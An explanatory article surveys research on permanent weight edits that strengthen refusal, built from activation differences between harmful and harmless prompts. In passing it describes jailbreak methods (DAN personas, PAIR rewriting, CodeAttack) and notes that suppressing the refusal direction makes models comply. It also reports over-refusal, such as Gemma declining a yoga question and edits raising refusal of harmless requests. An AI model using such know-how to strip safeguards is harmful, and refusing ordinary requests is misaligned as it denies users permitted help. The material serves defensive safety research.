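# Weight-space safety edits computed from activation differences in language models

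## What a weight-space safety edit is

A weight-space safety edit changes a language model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Engineers run the model under one condition in which it tends to answer and another in which it tends to refuse. They record its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, under both conditions and subtract one set from the other. They then use a formula to compute the weight change from this difference, and store that change in the weights once.

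*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies such edits as training-free methods. These methods do not use gradient training, the gradual adjustment of weights by which models usually learn. Of the 27 papers surveyed, 22 aimed at unsafe answers or jailbreaks, and only one used a method that changes the weights, ProFS, which is meant for removing toxic language.

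### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network first looks up a vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, which can be hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which is a small network of its own.

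Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in a way that makes editing easier to understand. Neither block overwrites a token's vector. Each computes something from the vector and adds the outcome to it, so the vector is a running total of its starting value and everything the earlier blocks have contributed. This running total is the residual stream. For one token in one layer, with x for the residual stream:

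x_mid = x + attention output

x_next = x_mid + MLP output

Each attention block has several heads working in parallel, which copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. An MLP block processes each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the model builds its answer one token at a time. A hidden activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer.

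Both kinds of block end by multiplying their intermediate result z by a write matrix W and adding the product Wz to the residual stream. An edit replaces W with W + ΔW, so the block adds an extra ΔWz for every token it processes, in every conversation. Later layers take their input from the same stream, and the extra term stays there unless one of them cancels it.

### Refusal and jailbreak prompts

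Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and to decline harmful ones with a reply called a refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replying "I can't fulfill that request" when asked how to rob a bank.

A jailbreak prompt words a harmful request so that the model complies anyway. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) studied three kinds. DAN prompts give the model a persona to play, PAIR rewrites the request until the model complies, and CodeAttack hides the request in program code. Other attacks append an adversarial suffix, a string of characters found by automated search that is usually meaningless to a human reader.

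### The difference of means

To compare two sets of prompts, researchers run the model on every prompt and record the activation at a chosen layer and token. They average the vectors within each set and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean activation over set A − mean activation over set B

Suppose activations had only two entries, averaging (5, 2) for refused requests and (1, 2) for answered ones. The difference would be (4, 0), since the averages differ only in the first entry. Real differences are spread over thousands of entries, but their direction still gives the line along which the two averages differ, and their length gives the distance between them. Averaging also removes much of the variation between prompts, such as in topic and phrasing, if it is the same in both sets.

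Using the average has a mathematical justification when the prompts come in pairs, such as the same request with and without an added instruction. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Transmuting prompts into weights* that the mean of the individual differences is the single vector that minimizes the total squared distance to them.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the difference of means to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They took these averages at every layer and at each token after the instruction in the chat template, the fixed marker tokens that wrap the instruction and mark the start of the assistant's turn. The difference between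 the two averages at each layer and token gave one candidate vector. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts while least disturbing other behaviour.

Arditi and colleagues then added the chosen vector to the activations at the layer it came from, for all tokens, while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. Models that normally answer such instructions refused them. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B declined because, it said, yoga can be dangerous. The same kind of edit can also weaken refusal, which the researchers took as a sign that current safety training is brittle.

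In each of these models, a few hundred prompts were enough to find one direction that largely mediates refusal. Arditi and colleagues called this an existence proof and warned that it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models. They also did not know what the direction represents, and said it could just as well be harm or danger.

In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues addressed that last doubt in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that activations at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last token of the template, just before the answer begins, cluster by whether the model will refuse. To test whether the two directions have different effects, they appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction changed the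 model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place. Without the added question, either shift could make the model refuse harmless requests.

Other studies suggest that refusal has more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions in 2025, any of which can control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed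 the style of the refusal, so it matters less for strengthening refusal than the geometry suggests.

### Four ways to change what a model does

A developer who wants a model to refuse more requests can write a safety prompt, an instruction that accompanies each request. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, as in the yoga example. Gradient fine-tuning trains the weights further on example answers, and a weight edit changes them using a formula.

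| Method | What changes | Cost at run time | Persists in a copied model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | The input text | Extra tokens with every request | No, someone has to supply the text again |
| Activation steering | The activations during a run | A small extra computation, and software that can intervene inside the model | No, the vector and the code have to travel separately |
| Gradient fine-tuning | The weights, by training | None once the changes are in the weights | Yes |
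| Weight edit | The weights, by formula | None | Yes |

Si and colleagues measured some of this overhead on LLaMA2-7B. The standard Llama 2 safety prompt raised the length of a typical input from 86 tokens to 216, and a longer prompt with worked examples raised it to 896. Steering with a refusal vector increased the average reply time from 8.6 to 10.8 seconds, but replies also grew from 324 to 403 tokens, so the time per token stayed at about 27 milliseconds. The main drawback of this kind of steering is therefore the special software it needs, more than the extra arithmetic. Si and colleagues did not test weight edits, so their statement that an edit causes no delay is an inference, though a safe one, because the edited matrix is the same size as the original and takes the same time to multiply.

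Whether a given form of steering can move into the weights is a question of algebra. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, showed that the shift has to be affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector b. Take a block whose output is Wz + c, where c is a constant called the bias. Steering turns this output into

M(Wz + c) + b = (MW)z + (Mc + b)

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary block with weights MW and bias Mc + b, so these can be stored in a standard model file that existing software can run unchanged. A rule such as "add the vector only if the request looks harmful" contains a threshold, so it is not affine and cannot be folded into the weights and bias this way. A permanent edit therefore applies to harmless requests too.

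Fine-tuning and weight edits both produce a file of modified weights, and they can start from the same data. *Steer2Edit* (2026), a method for turning steering vectors into weight edits, is compared with fine-tuning on the same examples that supplied the vectors. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights over many steps to make the example answers more likely, whereas an edit needs only recorded activations and a calculation. An edit does not have to add a direction. For example, the one in *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scales up attention heads that take part in detecting harm and producing refusals, without adding parameters.

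The main argument for a weight edit over a prompt is that the edit is permanent, since a prompt may work just as well. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) cites evidence that prompting matches, and sometimes beats, common steering methods when answer quality is taken into account. Prompts and steering are also easy to remove, which *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists as an advantage of steering. A provider has to load different weights to undo a weight edit.

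An edit also survives copying more easily than it survives further training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) stored steering edits in five models and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, undid on average 69% of the effect of an edit that had lowered refusal. Across all their runs, training reversed only 0.4% of the edits' changes to the weights, so the behaviour had partly returned through other weight changes.

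### The procedure and its assumptions

Published methods differ in detail but mostly follow the same course:

1. Choose two conditions to contrast, such as harmful and harmless requests, or one harmful request with and without a safety instruction.
2. Run the model under both and record its hidden activations.
3. Compute an update to the weights from the activation differences.
4. Place the update in particular layers and matrices, and set its strength.
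5. Test the edited model on harmful and harmless prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The first assumption behind this procedure is that the model already represents harm, because the edit can only strengthen the link between an existing signal and refusal. Cao and colleagues provide the best evidence for such a signal. In eight chat models, they fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that draw a flat boundary through activation space, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of these models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. At the request's last token, the probes still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the template's last token, in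 the versions with weakened refusal, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size. The signal had survived but its connection to refusal had weakened, which an edit might be able to repair. Cao and colleagues add that a probe shows what information the activations carry, not necessarily what the model uses.

Jailbreak prompts are a harder case. Chua and colleagues found that successful DAN prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Successful PAIR prompts suppressed the harm signal, and CodeAttack suppressed both. An edit that depends on a harm signal in the prompt therefore has little to act on with PAIR and CodeAttack. While the model was writing its harmful answer, the harm signal was strong for DAN and PAIR and weaker for CodeAttack, but by then the model had begun to comply.

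The procedure also assumes that the difference between refusing and answering is close to linear, so that a fixed direction captures it. Zhu and Khalili work out when this holds, assuming for simplicity that each set of activations forms a bell-shaped cloud. If both clouds are round and equally wide, the difference of means is the right direction. If they share some other shape, the direction must be corrected for that shape. If their shapes differ, no fixed vector is right everywhere, because the best direction depends on where the activation lies. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that harmful and useful prompts activate broadly overlapping sets of directions, with no separate region for safety. There can still be a consistent difference along one line inside the shared region, but the overlap makes side effects on harmless requests likely. *Weight Updates as Activation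 Shifts* (2026) establishes that changing weights and shifting activations are equivalent only to first order, so the equivalence may break down when the change is large.

Finally, the difference has to be similar across prompts. The mean is the best single vector for the prompts that produced it, but it can still fit them poorly. If requests about weapons shifted the activations one way and requests about fraud shifted them the opposite way, the mean would be close to zero and the edit would help with neither. This similarity has to be tested on held-out prompts.

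## Choosing the prompts to contrast and recording the activations

An activation difference contains everything that differs, on average, between two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are also longer, or more often about computers, the vector will represent length and computing as well as harm. Since the edit stores the whole vector in the weights, the choice of prompts largely determines what the edit does.

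### Harmful against harmless requests

The most common contrast is between harmful requests from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. Arditi and colleagues took harmful requests from four datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca. The model and chat template stay the same, but the requests can also differ in topic, wording and length. Many of the harmful requests involve hacking or fraud, while the harmless ones are more likely to be about cooking or travel.

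Pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one removes many of the unrelated differences between the two sets. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write harmful and harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb. For example, they paired a question about how to dispose of evidence after a crime with one about how to dispose of recyclable materials. They dropped pairs if GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, checked the rest by hand, and sampled pairs of similar length (14.0 and 13.8 tokens on average). The activations of eight chat models still largely separated the two kinds of question, so the models represent some difference beyond format, verb and length.

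How closely the prompts are matched also matters. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a harmless counterpart by hand for each harmful request, keeping its topic, grammatical form and requested output. One counterpart turned out to be harmful and another was malformed, but excluding both pairs changed the intervention results they rechecked by at most 0.81 percentage points.

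Matching the prompts by topic also shortens the difference vector. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found that topic-matched differences were about a tenth as long as unmatched ones in a two-billion-parameter model. Even with perfect matching, the vector still mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the model usually refuses the harmful prompt in each pair and answers the harmless one.

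### The same harmful request under two instructions

Another contrast keeps the harmful request fixed and changes the text around it. The model processes the request once inside a jailbreak prompt and once with a safety instruction, and the weight change is computed from the difference in activations between the two runs. The topic of the request cancels out, but the difference also reflects the jailbreak's persona and scenario and the safety instruction's length and stern tone.

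Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, and compared activations with and without each effective jailbreak. The differences clustered by jailbreak type, so a vector computed from one type partly reflects that type's wording. However, the average vectors for different types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they also share a component. Using several types of jailbreak in the fitting prompts should average out some of the wording and keep the shared component.

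The safety instruction has a more serious problem. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts make models refuse more but don't help them recognise harm. Three safety prompts moved the representations of harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, toward refusal, without noticeably separating them further. Llama 2 Chat already refused all of the harmful questions in this test, so adding its official safety prompt only raised its refusals of harmless ones, from 4% to 21%. The same prompt helped more in an early Mistral model, cutting compliance with harmful questions from 65% to 20% while raising refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 5%.

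Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found the same pattern in the behaviour of 13 newer and older models. They used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

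d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more readiness to refuse. For example, a model that refuses 84% of harmful and 16% of harmless requests has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If an instruction raises these shares to 98% and 50%, d′ is still about 2 but c falls to about −1. The model looks safer on harmful requests alone, yet it is no better at telling them from harmless ones.

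Gupta and Tanwisuth tested eight kinds of system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. After they accounted for the other factors, the kind of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% in d′. More specific prompts made models more likely to refuse but didn't reliably improve discrimination. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result depends mainly on the ten open-weight models, which are the ones an outside engineer could edit.

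A difference computed from a safety instruction is therefore likely to contain a general push toward refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues saw the effect of such a push when they computed steering vectors from harmful requests alone, by comparing roleplay prompts with and without a fictional scenario. The vectors reduced harmful compliance, but they also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

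Small differences in set-up between the contrasted prompts can also affect the result. In the original comparison by Chowdhury and colleagues, the plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a system message calling the model a helpful assistant, but the roleplay prompts did not, so the measured effect of roleplay included the effect of removing that message. Gemma's template does not accept system messages, so neither of its conditions had one, and it showed the same pattern.

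### Refused against answered requests

Researchers can also sort prompts by how the model responded. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) compares activations at the final input token between inputs the model refused and inputs it accepted. This targets the behaviour directly, but if the two sets contain different requests, the difference in activations will again partly reflect their topics and wording.

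Refused prompts can also differ in why the model refuses them, since models decline some questions for lack of knowledge rather than for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports separate directions for the two kinds of refusal. In a matched pair of prompts, adding the knowledge direction made the model talk more about what it did not know, while adding the safety direction made it talk more about safety. An engineer who wants a safety edit should therefore leave out prompts that the model refuses for lack of knowledge.

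Chua and colleagues held the request constant by comparing a refusal with a harmful answer to the same prompt. They obtained the harmful answer by suppressing the refusal direction, then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each response. Subtracting the averages cancels the request, but the difference also reflects the wording of the responses, because one is an apology and the other a set of instructions.

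A difference between responses may also reflect refusal without causing it. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They computed a harm direction from 100 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, and a refusal direction from refused and answered outputs. The two were nearly perpendicular at every layer. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 for each token the model generated turned 65% of harmful answers into refusals but made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same length changed about 13% of the harmful answers. The refusal direction worked in at most one of five trials. Although five trials are few, this result is a good reason to test a direction computed from outputs before storing it in the weights.

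### Which token to record

A token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the request is the first whose activation can reflect the whole request. The model predicts the first word of its answer slightly later, at the last template token.

Zhao and colleagues found that the first of these tokens reflects harmfulness and the second reflects refusal. They started from the observation that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. Ordinary examples could not separate harmfulness from refusal, because the model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones. The researchers therefore used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

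They also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last request token sorted both kinds of exception by harmfulness in all three models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did.

The same prompts can therefore yield two different vectors. The one from the end of the request is useful for detecting a dangerous request, while the one from the end of the template is closer to what an edit has to add. The recording position also matters for diagnosing jailbreaks. Chowdhury and colleagues found that, in late layers, successful roleplay prompts preserved 75% to 80% of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests at the request, but only 9% to 14% at the tokens that open the answer. Recording activations only at the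 request would miss most of this loss of contrast.

The choice of layer also affects how well the harmfulness and refusal directions separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Vectors recorded at layer 12 would therefore mix harmfulness and refusal even if the token were well chosen.

When the two prompts have different lengths, the comparison also has to match up corresponding tokens. Otherwise, it could compare a word in the request with a word in the persona. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares plain and altered prompts only on the tokens they share at the end.

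### Subtracting the effect of formatting

The chat template can distort a comparison even when the requests are identical. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) examines studies that compare a base model with the aligned model produced from it by chat and safety training. These studies usually give the aligned model its chat template and the base model plain text, so the raw difference in activations mixes the effect of training with the effect of formatting.

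In Nakamura's correction, both models first receive the same template. The researcher then subtracts the average shift between the models on harmless control prompts from the shift on harmful ones. This is a difference-in-differences, a method economists use to separate a policy's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

A small invented example shows why both steps matter. Suppose that the first entry of each activation measures refusal and the second measures formatting:

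| Model and format | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | (1, 1) | not needed |
| Base model, chat template | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Aligned model, chat template | (5, 9) | (2, 9) |

The naive difference for the harmful request is (5, 9) − (1, 1) = (4, 8), which is mostly formatting. Giving both models the template changes it to (5, 9) − (1, 3) = (4, 6), which is still mostly formatting because training also changed how the model responds to the template. That change also appears in the difference for the harmless request, (2, 9) − (1, 3) = (1, 6). Subtracting the harmless difference from the harmful one leaves (4, 6) − (1, 6) = (3, 0), the additional refusal that training produced for the harmful request.

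Nakamura applied the method to three pairs of models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and recording activations at the last prompt token. To count the dimensions of the shift, he put the differences for all harmful prompts into a matrix, one column per prompt. The effective rank is the smallest number of perpendicular directions that account for 95% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The table gives averages over layers and the cosine similarity between each version's leading direction and the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues.

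| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, naive | about 46 | about 34 | about 34 |
| Effective rank, same template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Effective rank, same template, average shift removed | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Similarity to refusal direction, naive | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Similarity, same template | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Similarity, difference-in-differences | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

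Matching the template cut the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9 but hardly improved the direction. The rank fell to between 12 and 17 because one large shift, common to all the prompts, makes up so much of the total that few other directions are needed to reach 95%. Without that shift, the rest spreads over nearly 80 directions, so the lower rank is not the number of dimensions that safety occupies. The shift is not specific to safety, since the harmless prompts contain it too. Low rank is not distinctive either, since unrelated contrasts such as English against French had effective ranks only about two to three times that of the safety contrast.

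The improvement in direction is partly a matter of algebra. Averaged over prompts, the difference-in-differences equals

(aligned harmful − aligned harmless) − (base harmful − base harmless)

The first bracket is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, so the result will agree with that direction to some extent by construction. Adding the second bracket is useful because it removes differences in topic and wording that the base model already represented in the same way.

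Nakamura also tested whether the measured directions affect behaviour. Suppressing the three leading directions of the template-matched matrix reduced refusal from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Suppressing random directions changed the refusal rate by at most three percentage points. In Llama, the second-largest direction had almost no effect by itself, so a direction's size is a poor guide to its importance. Nakamura recommends matching the format, subtracting the control shift and then testing the result on each model family.

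An engineer can use the same subtraction within a single model to clean up a safety instruction:

(harmful with instruction − harmful without it) − (harmless with instruction − harmless without it)

A double difference removes the effects of the instruction's tone and length, as long as they affect both kinds of request equally. It also removes the general push toward refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues computed a double difference of this kind between plain and roleplay prompts. Adding it at the start of the answer restored refusal in up to 100% of cases at the best settings. However, they computed and tested it on the same requests, and they treated the result as exploratory.

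### Sample size, pairs and scale

More prompts make the average more precise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a difference of means falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of randomly sampled comparison examples grows, with the other set fixed. When both sets are random samples, the total variance is

variance of set A / number in A + variance of set B / number in B

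Quadrupling both sets, for example from 32 to 128 prompts each, therefore halves the typical error. Halving it again would take 512 prompts per set. Published contrasts often use between 100 and 300 prompts per set; Chua and colleagues used 300. Nakamura's effective rank for one Llama layer rose from 9 with 50 prompts to 16 with 100, but only to 17 with 200. More prompts do not remove a confound. If every harmful prompt is long and the harmless ones are short, the estimated direction will mix length with harmfulness, even with a thousand prompts per set.

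With complete pairs, averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting one average from the other. But keeping the pairs lets an engineer check whether the differences agree or cancel, and look for more than one direction. It also gives a better estimate of the error, because subtracting within each pair removes variation in topic that both prompts share. Kompella and Mahajan resampled their 100 pairs 500 times with replacement and recomputed the harm directions each time. The similarity between the directions for English and the Indian languages stayed at 0.90 ± 0.01, so it hardly depended on which pairs they drew.

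An engineer also has to decide whether to rescale the vector. Ball and colleagues gave all their vectors the same length before comparing their effects, so that a jailbreak type would not look stronger just because its prompts produced a longer vector. Chua and colleagues scaled theirs to length 1. Arditi and colleagues kept the original length when adding the vector, which moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. Raw lengths are hard to compare across layers. In Sarvam-30B, the difference between refused and answered outputs grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. After normalising the vector, an engineer has to choose the edit's strength using validation prompts.

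### Fitting, validation and held-out prompts

The fitting prompts supply the activations, the validation prompts are used to choose the token, layer and strength, and the held-out prompts test the finished edit. Arditi and colleagues used 128 fitting prompts and 32 validation prompts in each set, and filtered both groups for overlap with their evaluation data. For their later experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues split the request pairs into roughly 25% for development, 25% for checking and 50% for testing, and fixed the settings before checking and testing.

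Both prompts in a pair belong in the same part of the split, as do all versions of a request. If the plain version of a request is in the fitting set and its jailbreak version is in the test set, the edit has already been fitted to that topic. A random split of one dataset has a similar weakness, because all of its prompts may share a style. A stricter test uses held-out prompts from other datasets.

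### Signs of a bad contrast

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed that a contrast can fail this stricter test badly. They trained classifiers on the activations of seven models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on harmful prompts from two other benchmarks.

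To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers replaced the prompts' harmful content but kept their structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the prompts, the classifiers recognised 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The classifiers had evidently learned the phrasing typical of harmful datasets. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well on the original datasets, another sign that wording was enough to separate them.

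Zheng and colleagues used matched questions and found that models still separated harmful from harmless requests when the wording was similar, which suggests that the fault lies in the contrast. The same tests work for a direction meant for an edit. An engineer can measure how far each prompt's activation extends along the direction and check whether harmless prompts score higher when they are longer, share a topic with the harmful set or contain alarming words. If they do, the edit will probably make the model refuse those prompts. A direction is also suspect if it changes greatly when some of the pairs are left out.

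A random vector of the same length is a useful control when testing the effect on behaviour. Ball and colleagues found that subtracting one from the activations lowered the success rate of previously successful jailbreaks from 100% to between 57% and 71%, sometimes because the answers no longer made sense. A safety direction has to lower the success rate clearly more than a random vector does, and the model has to give a coherent refusal.

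## Adding or removing a single direction in the weights

Once an engineer has a refusal direction, the simplest permanent edit is to make the model's blocks write more of it into the residual stream. To get rid of unwanted content, such as abusive language, an engineer removes a direction instead. These edits differ mainly in how strongly they change the activations on a given input, which determines which prompts they affect.

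### A constant shift

The most direct edit stores the push in a block's bias. If the block's output is Wz + c, and s is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the new bias is

c′ = c + αs

where α sets the strength. The block now adds αs to the residual stream for every token, whatever the input. Arditi and colleagues did the same thing temporarily when they steered models into refusing to discuss the benefits of yoga. Many open models, including the Llama family, have no bias at these points, so an engineer would have to add one to the architecture and use software that accepts it.

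A constant shift moves the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by the same amount, αs, so the gap between them at that layer stays the same and the shift doesn't help the model tell them apart. Later layers may respond unevenly to the shift, but the edit mostly makes the model more likely to refuse any request. The engineer can only look for an α large enough that the model refuses harmful requests but small enough that it still answers harmless ones.

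### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, proposed an edit that needs no bias. Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the mean of the rows of W. Every column of the added matrix s w̄ᵀ is a multiple of s, which makes this a rank-one update. Multiplying the new matrix by an input z gives

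W′z = Wz + α(w̄·z)s

The block still shifts its output along s, but the strength of the shift is now α(w̄·z), which depends on the input. Because w̄ is the average of the rows of W, this strength equals α times the average entry of the block's original output Wz.

As a two-dimensional example, let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, s = (0, 1) and α = 0.5. The rows of W are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so their mean is w̄ = (0.5, 1).

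| Input z | Original output Wz | w̄·z | Push along s | Edited output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 | +1 | (2, 3) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −2) | 0 | 0 | (2, −2) |
| (−2, −1) | (−2, −2) | −2 | −1 | (−2, −3) |

The edit pushes the first input toward refusal, leaves the second unchanged and pushes the third away from refusal.

Abu Shairah and colleagues justify the formula by its effect on an average input, which it should move toward refusal. Writing z̄ for the average input splits the push into two parts:

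α(w̄·z)s = α(w̄·z̄)s + α(w̄·(z − z̄))s

The first part is a constant shift. The second depends on how the input differs from the average, and it can strengthen, cancel or reverse the shift. The edit may therefore do little to strengthen refusal on prompts with unusual activations, and jailbreak prompts are often unusual. The formula also doesn't guarantee that w̄·z̄ is positive. In any matrix where it is negative, a positive α weakens refusal.

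The average entry of a block's output also has no obvious connection with harm. The edit changes the gap between harmful and harmless requests along s by α times w̄·(z̄ for harmful − z̄ for harmless), which may be positive or negative. An engineer can compute this number for each matrix before editing. The changes from dozens of matrices add up, so a few with the wrong sign may not matter, but only tests on real prompts can show whether the total has the right sign.

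### How ROSI selects its direction

Abu Shairah and colleagues computed the difference between mean activations on 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions, typically at the last token of the prompt. They compared candidate directions from different layers on validation prompts and chose the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on harmless prompts at or below 0.1.

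KL divergence measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ with and without the intervention, and is zero when they are identical. If a model gave two possible next words a probability of 50% each, a shift to 71% and 29% would produce a divergence of about 0.1. The limit on this divergence excludes directions that greatly disturb ordinary answers. But the average divergence can be small even when predictions change a lot on a few prompts, so refusals still need to be counted separately.

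### Results on models with safety training

The researchers tested nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured refusal on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used Llama Guard 3 to classify the responses. They also counted how many of 512 ordinary Alpaca instructions the models answered. They tested jailbreaks with several collections, including DAN prompts and WildJailbreak, which draws on tactics found in real conversations, and used WildGuard to classify those responses. The table gives percentages before and after the edit.

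| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | DAN attack success | WildJailbreak attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 5.3 → 1.0 | 42.3 → 8.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.5 → 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 14.8 → 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
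| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 36.0 → 7.0 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.8 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 98.6 | 52.7 → 6.7 | 93.7 → 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 40.3 → 11.7 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 32.3 → 5.0 | 81.2 → 43.9 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 52.0 → 15.3 | 89.4 → 44.6 |

Refusal of plainly harmful requests rose in every model, though most had little room to improve. The jailbreak results are better evidence because the attacks look quite different from the plain instructions used to compute the direction. Attack success fell in almost every case, often by more than half. In the Qwen and Yi models, however, WildJailbreak still succeeded 37% to 62% of the time after the edit, even though these models now refused more than 99% of direct requests. The edit may push unusual prompts less strongly toward refusal,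 but the benchmark scores don't establish the cause. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend combining ROSI with other defences.

The edit increased refusals of harmless requests most in the smallest models. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that refusals of harmful requests rose by more than answers to harmless ones fell in these models. That comparison gives both kinds of request equal weight, but most real requests are harmless. If 100 of every 10,000 requests to Qwen2.5 0.5B were harmful, the edit would make the model refuse about 9 more harmful requests and about 710 more harmless ones. In the 7B and 14B models, the share of harmless requests answered fell by at most one percentage point. Alpaca instructions are also easy cases, since few of them resemble harmful requests.

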